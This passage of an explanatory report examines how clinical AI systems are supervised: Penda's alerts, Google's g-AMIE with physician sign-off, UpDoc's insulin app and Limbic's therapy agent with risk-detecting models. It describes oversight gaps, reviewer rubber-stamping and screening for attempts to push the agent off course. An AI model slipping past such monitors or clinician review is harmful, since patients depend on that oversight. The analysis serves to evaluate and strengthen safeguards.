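Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public that it was important because it went beyond simulated tests. Penda's medical chief, Robert Korom, had already told TIME after the 2025 results that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this".

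### Is the freedom to ignore an alert a safeguard?

The trial's reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers had to read the alerts but were offered no incentives to follow the advice. They followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed at least some of the advice, since only 232 responses rejected it outright.

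On these figures, clinicians who were free to ignore the tool ignored far more good advice than bad. An earlier review suggests that this freedom is also a poor way to filter good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,469 consultations from 2024, when clinicians still had to press the button. Kenyan doctors who assessed them found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these (58%) reached the final record. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

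The comparison may be unfair as evidence of automation bias. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already entered. A clinician who changed nothing in such a case would appear to have adopted harmful advice, while one who changed nothing after good advice would appear to have ignored it. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result. An internal audit by Penda had found no unsafe advice in 99 earlier cases. If the true rate had been 7.8%, there would be about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none, so Penda's team probably used a more lenient standard.

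Requiring clinicians to obey the model would be a poor remedy, because it has access only to the record and sometimes misinterprets even that. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, despite having documented that the patient was vomiting everything. Penda could ask clinicians for a one-line reason whenever they leave an alert red, and have a senior colleague review a sample. This would take a few seconds per alert and would show whether clinicians had considered the alert or dismissed it by reflex, which the left-in-red rate doesn't show.

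For now, that supervision is up to Penda. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided the tool fell outside its remit. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm and "oversight has to stay active".

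## An interviewing system that withholds advice until a physician signs: Google's AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questions the patient itself by text chat and works out a diagnosis and a plan, whereas at Penda a clinician questions the patient and a model checks the record. Because the law generally reserves individual diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals, Google built a version called g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE") that withholds its conclusions from the patient until a doctor has reviewed them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a test of it with actors. Google's parent company paid for the work and employs all the authors.

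### Interview first, advice later

g-AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models, and divides the work among three components.

The first component interviews the patient. It takes a general medical history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions that help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises the information it has collected, asks for corrections and tells the patient that a doctor will receive the transcript.

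The second component checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis specific to the patient, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle changes to suit the patient's needs. If the component finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. The interviewing component is already instructed not to advise, but a model tuned to be helpful may still offer a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

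After the chat, the third component writes a clinical note. It summarises the patient's account and any measurements, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message explaining them to the patient.

A doctor later opens a separate interface, the "clinician cockpit", which shows the transcript beside the note and the draft message. She can edit everything except the transcript. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

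The advice therefore has a human in the loop, but the interview is an autonomous function, and nobody is there to add a question that g-AMIE omits.

### Sixty simulated cases

Actors played patients in 60 written cases, each presented once to g-AMIE, once to an early-career primary care doctor, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 doctors, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants were also barred from giving advice and had to write the same kind of note and message as g-AMIE. Half the cases involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle independently.

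Twenty more experienced doctors then acted as overseers, without knowing who had conducted each interview. Another 19 doctors, who had the correct answers, rated the interviews and the notes before and after editing. Software scored whether the top diagnosis was right.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
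| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage. None of the clinicians had been trained to work this way, and doctors in particular learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis, which they usually share with the patient. The clinicians also had to type, which suits a language model better than it suits most doctors. The results are good evidence that g-AMIE can do this unusual job, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform a doctor who can see and examine the patient.

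The warning signs also need careful interpretation, because each case had a list of ten and a good clinician would not necessarily ask about all of them. In 120 simulated visits, a newer Google system, which talks to patients by audio and video, did worse than experienced doctors at identifying critical warning signs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

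The rater thought six of g-AMIE's 60 interviews might contain individual advice, but none definitely did. Nine interviews by doctors and three by nurse practitioners and physician assistants definitely contained such advice. Before the overseer had seen the case, one doctor told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were needed to adjust her medication.

Only one rater judged each interview, and it is not always clear what counts as advice. g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably minor advice. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations turn by turn, they agreed 80% of the time. A manufacturer that promises a regulator "no individual advice" would need to define the term more precisely.

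### What the overseers changed

The overseers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, often after editing them. In half the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan. Common changes included adding tests or more urgent care, removing invented details, and shortening notes that were much longer than the clinicians' own.

Independent raters judged that these edits improved diagnostic quality in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and reduced it in 13. In the plans, the edits made the choice of tests worse but improved follow-up. The raters also thought that 43% of the patient messages had not received appropriate edits.

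The same overseers helped more when a human had written the note. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of the doctors' cases and 17% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases. The earlier formula for accuracy after review roughly predicts this, since the accuracy of g-AMIE's top diagnosis was above the 76% break-even point from Chanda's dermatology study and that of both groups of clinicians was below it. Some of the difference may be regression towards the mean, since a weak note has more room to improve. The comparison with the formula is also inexact, because the raters scored quality on a scale, whereas the formula counts answers as right or wrong.

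An overseer who missed the conversation is at less of a disadvantage after a text chat than after a spoken visit, because the transcript contains everything that either side wrote. She can use it to catch invented or missing facts in the note. One of g-AMIE's notes left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could correct that by comparing the note with the transcript, and Vedadi and colleagues found that overseers consistently corrected such errors.

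The overseer can't ask the patient a follow-up question. If g-AMIE's interview didn't cover whether the pain came on after meals, she has to guess or request a new consultation. In interviews after the study, overseers complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. A third option, sending one question back to the patient, would probably resolve many doubts with little extra work, though the patient would wait longer for an answer.

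Sixty cases are too few to conclude that the overseers should have left the notes alone. They had no training in the task, and some edited with billing or other clinicians in mind, which the raters may not have valued. Adding a warning about when to seek urgent care might also matter a great deal to one patient but hardly change a quality score. Still, a clinic could not assume that a doctor's signature meant the diagnosis had improved. It might do better to have doctors focus on follow-up and urgency, and change a diagnosis only when they can point to something in the transcript that contradicts it.

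### Real patients in Boston

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tried AMIE with real patients at a large primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The study did not test delayed sign-off, because it used a different version of AMIE that told patients about possible diagnoses directly, worded as topics to discuss with their doctor, while another doctor supervised the chat live.

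One hundred adults completed a chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervising doctor could watch by screen sharing. The first 50 chats used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow, so the results combine two models.

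The supervisors had instructions to stop a chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They stopped none of the 100 chats, but a true rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with that result. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system's limits.

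The preprint describes three occasions when supervisors spoke up: one to rule out a possible emergency, one to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version in *The Lancet*, reports one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases. It is unclear why this count is higher. Either way, a live supervisor settled the matter immediately, whereas a doctor reading the transcript the next day would have had to contact the patient again.

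AMIE listed up to seven diagnoses per case. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. A panel took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. But the treating doctors who wrote those charts could have read AMIE's list beforehand, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the doctors.

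Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses, or between the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had more information, including the patient's records, AMIE's transcript and, for in-person visits, a physical examination. AMIE's plans stayed in the research files, so no patient's care depended on them.

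The treating doctors returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16, they had no chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the material helpful 33 times. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did 25 times, though not necessarily for the better. One doctor rated the chat as somewhat harmful. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the doctor feared that seeing lymphoma among the possible diagnoses had made the patient anxious. Under g-AMIE's rules, a doctor could have removed lymphoma from the message before the patient read it.

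### More patients per doctor, but longer waits

Live supervision occupies a doctor for the whole chat, so it cannot save doctors' time. At Alan, a French telehealth company, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. This is less demanding, but the number of doctors on duty still limits the number of conversations. With delayed review, interviews can take place at any hour, however many doctors are on duty, but a doctor still has to read every case.

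Vedadi and colleagues found that overseeing g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than full text consultations had in an earlier study. If a text consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12, a doctor could review 40 cases in eight hours, compared with 24 full consultations. If one case in 15 also needs a full consultation, as in the simulation, the doctor could handle 36 cases.

That gain is useful, but seeing patients by typing is slow. If the doctor could deal with each patient in 15 minutes by talking, she would manage 32 in the same day without g-AMIE and about 37 with it. Overseers also found the editing mentally demanding, and a doctor on her thirtieth long note may read less closely than one in a study. Shorter notes would help if they kept the details she needs to check.

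Requiring a physician's signature delays advice. Suppose a patient finishes describing abdominal pain to g-AMIE at 9 p.m. The doctor starts at 8 a.m. with ten cases ahead in the queue and reaches this one at 10, so the patient waits 13 hours. That delay could be dangerous if the patient has appendicitis. Moving the case to the front of the queue would save two hours. Saving the other 11 would require a doctor on duty overnight or a system that can send the patient to hospital without a doctor's approval.

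g-AMIE's own rules could get in the way. Read literally, the ban on individual recommendations covers "go to hospital now", and none of the three components, as Vedadi and colleagues describe them, has the job of raising an alarm. The Boston study does not fill the gap, because none of its patients went on to emergency care. Nor can a clinic assume that screening beforehand will find every unsuitable case. Two people who began the Boston study turned out to want to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

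Using the model's confidence to decide which cases a doctor reads first also looks unpromising. In Boston, AMIE grew more confident as a conversation went on, but its confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right. A deterministic rule that shows emergency instructions when a patient reports certain symptoms would be easier to test, but it would need an exception to the ban on advice and would send some people to hospital unnecessarily.

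Whether the wait does harm also depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. A patient whose next available appointment is on Thursday gains from an answer on Tuesday morning, but one who would have gone to an emergency department that night may stay at home to wait for the doctor's review. Google is now working with the health-care provider Included Health on a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. If that study includes delayed review, the researchers should record how long each urgent case waited for a doctor and what the patient did in the meantime.

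## An insulin coach whose language model does not set the dose: UpDoc

UpDoc is a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician approves a method of calculating insulin doses, and the software then applies it for weeks, whereas with Google's g-AMIE a doctor approves each message before the patient reads it. Patients report their blood sugar by talking or typing to a conversational program, and a deterministic rule calculates how much insulin they should inject. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. Its maker, also called UpDoc, describes it as the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients.

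People who take insulin often need their dose changed several times, a process called titration. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages nerves and blood vessels over years, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low blood sugar, within hours. According to *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), clinicians typically adjust doses at visits three to six months apart, and most patients on insulin end up with a poorly adjusted dose.

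### The clinician approves the rule

According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the algorithm that adjusts the dose, the glucose targets, and the safety protocols for high or low readings and related symptoms. The patient's app collects glucose readings, meals, symptoms and whether the patient took the insulin. The app relies on two cloud programs, the "Conversation Service", which handles the voice and text exchanges, and the "Clinical Service", which presumably computes the dose, since the calculation takes place in the cloud and follows the clinician's settings.

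UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes several more limits. By default, one adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%. Increases come every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can come daily, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

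The clinician therefore approves the plan but not each dose. This is supervision by exception, although the patient can still refuse to inject. In a 2023 trial of an earlier system, patients averaged about seven automated dose adjustments in eight weeks, so a clinician with 100 such patients would check 100 plans instead of about 700 dose adjustments. But a mistake in a plan affects every dose calculated from it.

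### From a spoken reading to a new dose

Suppose a patient injects 20 units of long-acting insulin every night, and her clinician has entered this invented rule:

- Aim for a fasting glucose of 80 to 130 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre of blood).
- Every three days, average the last three fasting readings. Raise the dose by 10% if the average is above 130, or by 20% if it is above 180.
- If any reading is below 70, lower the dose by 10% that day and tell the patient to eat something sweet.
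- Otherwise leave the dose alone, and never exceed 40 units.

Her first two readings are 146 and 150. On the third morning she says, "One fifty-four, before breakfast. I took my insulin last night and I feel fine." The conversation service turns this into four entries: a glucose of 154, fasting, insulin taken, no symptoms. The clinical service averages the three readings, gets 150, and adds 10% to the dose. The new dose, 22 units, is within both limits, so the conversation service tells her to inject it tonight.

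The same entries always produce the same dose, however she words her report. Engineers can also run the rule on thousands of combinations of readings and check every result, which nobody can do for free-form advice. A law firm quoted in DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) thinks separating the conversation from the decision engine makes a device easier to validate.

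### A correct rule with a wrong reading

Suppose instead that she skipped dinner and her third reading is 62. She says "sixty-two", but the software records 162. Under the rule, the software should lower her dose to 18 units and tell her to eat something sweet. With the wrong entry, the average is about 153, so it raises the dose to 22 units and doesn't mention food. The missing food advice is the more urgent failure because her blood sugar is already low.

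Nothing in the output looks wrong, because 22 units was the right answer in the first example. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) therefore places the main risk where the model extracts facts and passes them on, and treats an invented dose as a lesser risk. The model can get a number right and still put it in the wrong field, such as by recording an after-breakfast reading as fasting. It could also record a missed injection as taken, and the rule would then raise a dose that might have been adequate if the patient had injected it.

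The table shows which checks could catch these errors, based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Check | 62 recorded as 162 | After-meal reading recorded as fasting | Missed dose recorded as taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| App shows the entries and asks the patient to confirm | Likely | Likely, if it shows the timing | Likely |
| Reading comes straight from a glucose meter | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on the size of the dose | Reduce the harm only | Reduce the harm only | Reduce the harm only |
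| Question about symptoms | Only if she feels unwell and mentions it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Clinician reads the log | Unlikely, without the meter's record | Perhaps, if the reading stands out | Unlikely |

UpDoc can receive readings from a Bluetooth meter or a continuous glucose monitor, which is the best protection against a misheard number. But it also accepts spoken readings, and voice is supposed to help patients who find connected devices difficult. The FDA's decision summary doesn't mention asking patients to confirm what the software heard. If UpDoc asked them to confirm every entry, many would soon say yes out of habit. It could instead ask only when a similar-sounding number would change the instruction, as with 62 and 162 here.

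Errors can also occur when the conversation service tells the patient the dose, for example if the clinical service computes 18 and the conversation service says 80. These errors are easier to prevent because the software can compare the number in the sentence with the computed dose and block any mismatch. If the model did the clinical work itself, a filter would have to assess whether its advice was sound. UpDoc's app also displays the current insulin instructions, so patients can check what they heard.

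### What the clearance rested on

In its 510(k), UpDoc claimed equivalence to d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin-dosing system, which the FDA had cleared in 2019. Both systems calculate the next dose from glucose readings and a clinician's prescription. According to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, d-Nav could already send patients a new dose "without concurrence from the prescriber". UpDoc's new features were the voice and chat interfaces, the use of symptoms and the lock.

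The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The review took 85 days. The company did no clinical testing, according to its own summary, and the decision summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The FDA based the clearance on usability studies and software documentation. In the usability studies, patients and clinicians completed all the critical tasks without errors that could compromise safety. The documentation covered design, testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity, at the level the FDA expects of software that could seriously harm patients.

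Skipping a clinical trial is defensible for a calculator that applies a clinician's own rule, since doctors have used such rules for years. However, d-Nav takes its readings from a keypad or a meter, so equivalence to d-Nav is no evidence that UpDoc records spoken numbers correctly. The company may have tested this thoroughly, but the FDA did not publish an error rate for spoken readings or say how many people in the usability studies spoke instead of typing.

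Innolitics found no clinical trial data in d-Nav's submission either. However, Muoio reports in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* that a randomised trial of d-Nav with 181 patients appeared in *The Lancet* in the same month as its clearance. Muoio adds that a small team of health professionals helped to produce and deliver the recommendations, so the service relied on people as well as software.

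### Changes UpDoc can make without asking again

The FDA also cleared a PCCP for UpDoc. The decision summary promises six categories of change but lists five, the same number as in the company's summary:

- different default targets, averaging periods, maximum doses and symptom definitions
- new insulin products
- more dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates
- changes to the interface, including new languages
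- new ways of entering data

These changes must all keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. They must also pass every automated test, and data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. UpDoc therefore can't use the plan to let a language model choose doses. For any change outside the plan, the company must determine whether it needs a new FDA submission.

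A language model could still influence the dose if it estimated carbohydrates from a patient's description of a meal. Suppose a clinician prescribes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and the patient reports eating "a bowl of pasta". If the model records 60 grams, the rule gives six units, and if it records 90, the rule gives nine. The arithmetic is deterministic, but the model's estimate effectively sets the dose. Nothing in the plan suggests that UpDoc intends to use the model this way, and the company could avoid the problem by making patients enter the grams themselves.

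Adding a language may also be riskier than its classification as an interface change implies. If a Spanish-speaking patient said *sesenta* (60) and the system recorded *setenta* (70), the patient would get no dose reduction and no advice to eat under the invented rule. Test recordings could reveal such errors, but even if 300 recordings produced none, the true error rate could still be 1%, which would mean three or four wrong readings a year for someone who reports by voice every day.

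The public list doesn't include replacing the language model. A new model couldn't change the dosing rule, but it could record the same spoken reading differently. UpDoc should at least repeat its speech tests before switching models.

### The 2023 trial

UpDoc's founders, Ashwin Nayak and Sharif Vakili, had earlier led an eight-week randomised trial of voice-based insulin titration at Stanford University. Half of the 32 patients received an Amazon smart speaker loaded with the researchers' software. Each day the software asked about their fasting glucose and insulin use, then told them whether to change the dose. The other half received a speaker with daily reminders to fill in a log, and their clinicians adjusted their insulin as usual.

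| Outcome | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | more than 56 days |
| Patients whose glucose reached the target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Dose adjustments per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin doses taken, by patients' reports | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

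The difference in the share of patients reaching their target was 56 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 91. There was probably a benefit, but the interval is so wide that its size is uncertain. Nayak and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to frequent adjustments and good adherence. The trial didn't compare the voice coach with any other way of adjusting doses so often, so a nurse phoning patients might have achieved much the same. The control group's glucose also got worse, which may exaggerate the effect, and patients in that group may have taken some of their apparently missed doses without logging them.

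Stanford's announcement, *'Smart speaker' shows potential for better self-management of Type 2 diabetes* (Flynn, 2024), claims that patients with the software needed far fewer doctor's appointments, but in the paper both groups averaged 1.3 visits to a diabetes professional.

We can learn little about a language model from the trial, because Nayak's team describes the software as "rules based and deterministic" and finished building it in February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It ran on Amazon's Alexa platform and handled only once-daily insulin, whereas the cleared app also handles mealtime and mixed insulins. DHInsights overstates the trial's results by presenting them as findings about the technology the FDA cleared. The results support frequent titration by a fixed rule, with a clinician able to intervene, as clinicians did for four of the 16 patients.

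The trial could also have measured how often the software mishears a reading. Patients logged data on an average of 50 days, which gave about 800 daily check-ins to compare with the readings stored in their glucose meters. The paper reports no such comparison, but UpDoc could make one now with the hospitals that adopt its app.

### The claim to be first

In June 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced the first software medical device "that uses patient-facing large language models". The FDA's public documents describe voice and chat interfaces but don't mention a language model. According to 2024 press reports cited by Innolitics, the company was using several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. Whether the cleared version uses any of them isn't public.

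When the announcement came out, Innolitics wasn't sure it referred to the December clearance. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects the two, but attributes the word "first" to UpDoc. In September, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". The same article quotes Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, and describes his company as using "agentic AI", but doesn't address the apparent contradiction.

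Both claims could be true if UpDoc's language model isn't integral enough to meet the FDA's definition of a generative AI-enabled device. A patient can type readings into the app and get the same dose without any conversation, so the agency may consider the model an optional way of entering data. Alternatively, the version the FDA reviewed may have used other speech software. UpDoc's claim is plausible but unverified, and the company could settle the question by naming the model in the cleared version.

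If the FDA regards the model as optional, its definition leaves out a risk. For a patient who always speaks to the app, the model supplies every number the rule uses. A regulator could keep the narrow definition and still require companies to publish how often the app records a wrong value from a conversation.

UpDoc's announcement also describes a platform that arranges laboratory tests, coordinates care teams and writes in the patient's record, but the FDA cleared only the instructions for insulin treatment. Some of the other functions may not need clearance, but hospitals shouldn't treat the clearance as evidence that they work. The company's investors include Eli Lilly, which sells some of the insulins the app supports. That is a good reason to leave the choice of insulin and algorithm with the clinician.

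### What a fixed rule gives up

A rule can use only the facts it has fields for. Suppose the patient on 20 units mentions that she is about to start steroid tablets, which usually raise blood sugar. A clinician would plan ahead, but the invented rule would not increase her dose until her readings rose. If she needed 30 units, 10% increases every three days would take about two weeks to reach that dose. A short course of steroids might be over by then, leaving her on too much insulin until low readings brought the dose down.

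The lock is another drawback. Read literally, UpDoc's summary means that the app could lock when a patient mentions a sore throat, if the plan doesn't cover sore throats. Some patients would learn not to mention symptoms, which would weaken one of the app's main safety features.

There is little evidence that more adaptive software would do better. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in people with type 1 diabetes by Unsworth and colleagues, who compared a calculator that adapted its advice to the individual with one that didn't. They found no significant difference in glucose control. Participants accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's mealtime recommendations and 93.5% of the non-adaptive one's, so distrust of the adaptive calculator may have hidden a benefit. The analysis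 included only 33 people, and type 1 diabetes requires different dosing decisions from those UpDoc handles.

AJMC (2026) reports a six-month randomised trial in which AI-generated insulin recommendations controlled glucose about as well as physicians' recommendations. Clinicians accepted up to 97% of the AI's advice. They may have done so because the advice was good or because they rarely questioned it, and the trials of deliberately wrong advice described earlier make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

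Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's commentary, predicts that companies will let the model make slightly more of the decision with each new product. A cautious first step would be to let the model postpone a dose increase and alert the clinician when a patient mentions steroids, illness or a missed meal, but not set a dose. If the model missed such a remark, the patient would be no worse off than under the fixed rule. A false alarm would take a few minutes of the clinician's time and might leave the patient's blood sugar high for a few more days, so UpDoc would need to measure how often false alarms happened.

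## A therapy agent supervised through alerts: Limbic's Unpacked

UpDoc's app talks to patients to collect numbers for a dosing rule. In talking therapy, the conversation is the treatment, and nobody can write a rule that gives the right reply to everything a depressed person might say. On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss devices that use generative AI to provide such therapy. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025).

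### How the FDA's advisers ranked therapy chatbots

The FDA asked members of its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical device, a language model that treats major depression in adults who aren't in therapy. In the basic version, a clinician prescribes it and the patient uses it alone at home. The agency then reduced the clinician's role in stages. The company would sell the device over the counter to people with an existing diagnosis, then let it diagnose people who had never seen a clinician about their symptoms, and finally extend it to several conditions related to sadness. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the members considered each of these versions significantly riskier than the prescription version.

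Much of the members' concern was about diagnosis. A clinician who diagnoses depression has to rule out other illnesses, judge its severity and notice suicidal thoughts, and they did not think current AI could do this reliably. They would consider over-the-counter treatment only for people with mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as that for supervised use.

Even the prescription version leaves the patient alone with the software, so many of the safeguards the members asked for deal with patients who get worse. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree a plan in case symptoms escalated. The FDA notes that they also suggested a one-tap button for emergency help. In trials, they wanted companies to count false negatives (dangers the device failed to detect), and they thought testing should begin with clinicians overseeing the device. The law firm Arnall Golden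 Gregory read all 116 public comments sent to the agency and found that they also focused heavily on recognising and responding to crises (AGG's *Paranoid Android*).

One committee member, Dr Liran, asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company uses licensed counsellors to step into its chatbot's conversations, answered that regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users. Another speaker, Brooke Trainum, pointed out that people often ignore frequent alerts.

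Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described much closer supervision. His team's chatbot, Therabot, had improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. During the trial, software checked for signs of a crisis, but staff also read every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. Few clinics could sustain that for long, and staff who have to read every message save little time by using a chatbot.

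### Telephone therapy without FDA authorisation

Unpacked, from the London company Limbic, relies more on software to decide when a clinician is needed. Since late August 2026 it has offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by telephone to people on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. CBT teaches people to examine the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed or anxious. An AI voice agent conducts scheduled 20-minute sessions, and patients can also call at any hour to check in (Giese, 2026, *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device*). Patients need only a landline, which matters for older people who don't use apps.

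Licensed clinicians employed by Limbic remain responsible for every patient. In its announcement, Limbic says these clinicians review patients' progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take it over. If a patient is at immediate risk, the clinician follows an emergency protocol. The agent's replies reach the patient without anyone approving them, and clinicians step in only when needed. Google's g-AMIE, by contrast, holds back its advice until a doctor has signed off on it.

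Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and people over 80 with signs of frailty. MedTech Dive adds that patients must speak English. Giese thinks these exclusions, together with the clinicians' oversight, put Unpacked at the "limited" end of the consequences axis on the FDA's proposed grid. That is questionable, because the exclusions make a crisis less likely without reducing how serious it would be. A patient may still develop suicidal thoughts in the fifth week of treatment. The screening also depends partly on what people disclose at the start, and those who hide suicidal thoughts then may later mention them only indirectly.

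Unpacked reaches patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The agency agrees not to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation, while a company collects data on its device. Depending on the device, it may also choose not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the device must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects companies to apply for authorisation later, using data from the pilot. MedTech Dive lists three other participants: Dexcom, with a programme for people with diabetes or at risk of it; Cadence, with a tool for high blood pressure; and SonderMind, with another mental health app.

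The FDA asks pilot applicants for data showing that a device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. But FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), posted shortly before Limbic joined, states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Giese's conclusion from Limbic's selection, that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market, is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

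The exemption applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that pays for better outcomes instead of for each session. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said that the low payment rates almost assume the use of new technology, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare enrollees*. Paying for outcomes gives Limbic an incentive to make its therapy work but a weaker one to prevent rare disasters, because one missed crisis among thousands of patients barely changes the average outcome.

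### From the patient's words to the agent's reply

Limbic surrounds a general-purpose language model with what it calls a cognitive layer, a set of smaller models and rules that process each message before and after the language model does. Suppose a patient says, "I didn't go to my sister's birthday. They have more fun without me anyway." Based on Giese's description, the software would handle this message in five steps.

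1. **Screening the message.** A risk detector looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or of abuse towards others. Separate models look for sensitive topics and for attempts to push the agent off course. If the risk detector fires, the software sends the patient to a human instead of the language model. This message is ambiguous, because it could express ordinary low mood or something worse.
2. **Estimating the patient's state.** If the message passes, one model estimates which of 16 thoughts, feelings and behaviours relevant to CBT are present. Here it might pick out withdrawal from other people. Another model keeps a list of the patient's problems and what to discuss next.
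3. **Choosing a technique.** A hand-tuned decision tree, based on a CBT manual, selects what the agent should do, such as asking what evidence supports the thought. The tree is a deterministic rule, like the one that sets UpDoc's doses, but it works from the models' estimates.
4. **Building the prompt.** The software combines the message, the clinical context and material for the chosen technique into a tightly constrained prompt. The language model might then draft, "What makes you think they had more fun without you?"
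5. **Checking the draft.** Further models check whether the draft is safe and clinically sound and whether the language model followed its instructions. Only then does the agent speak.

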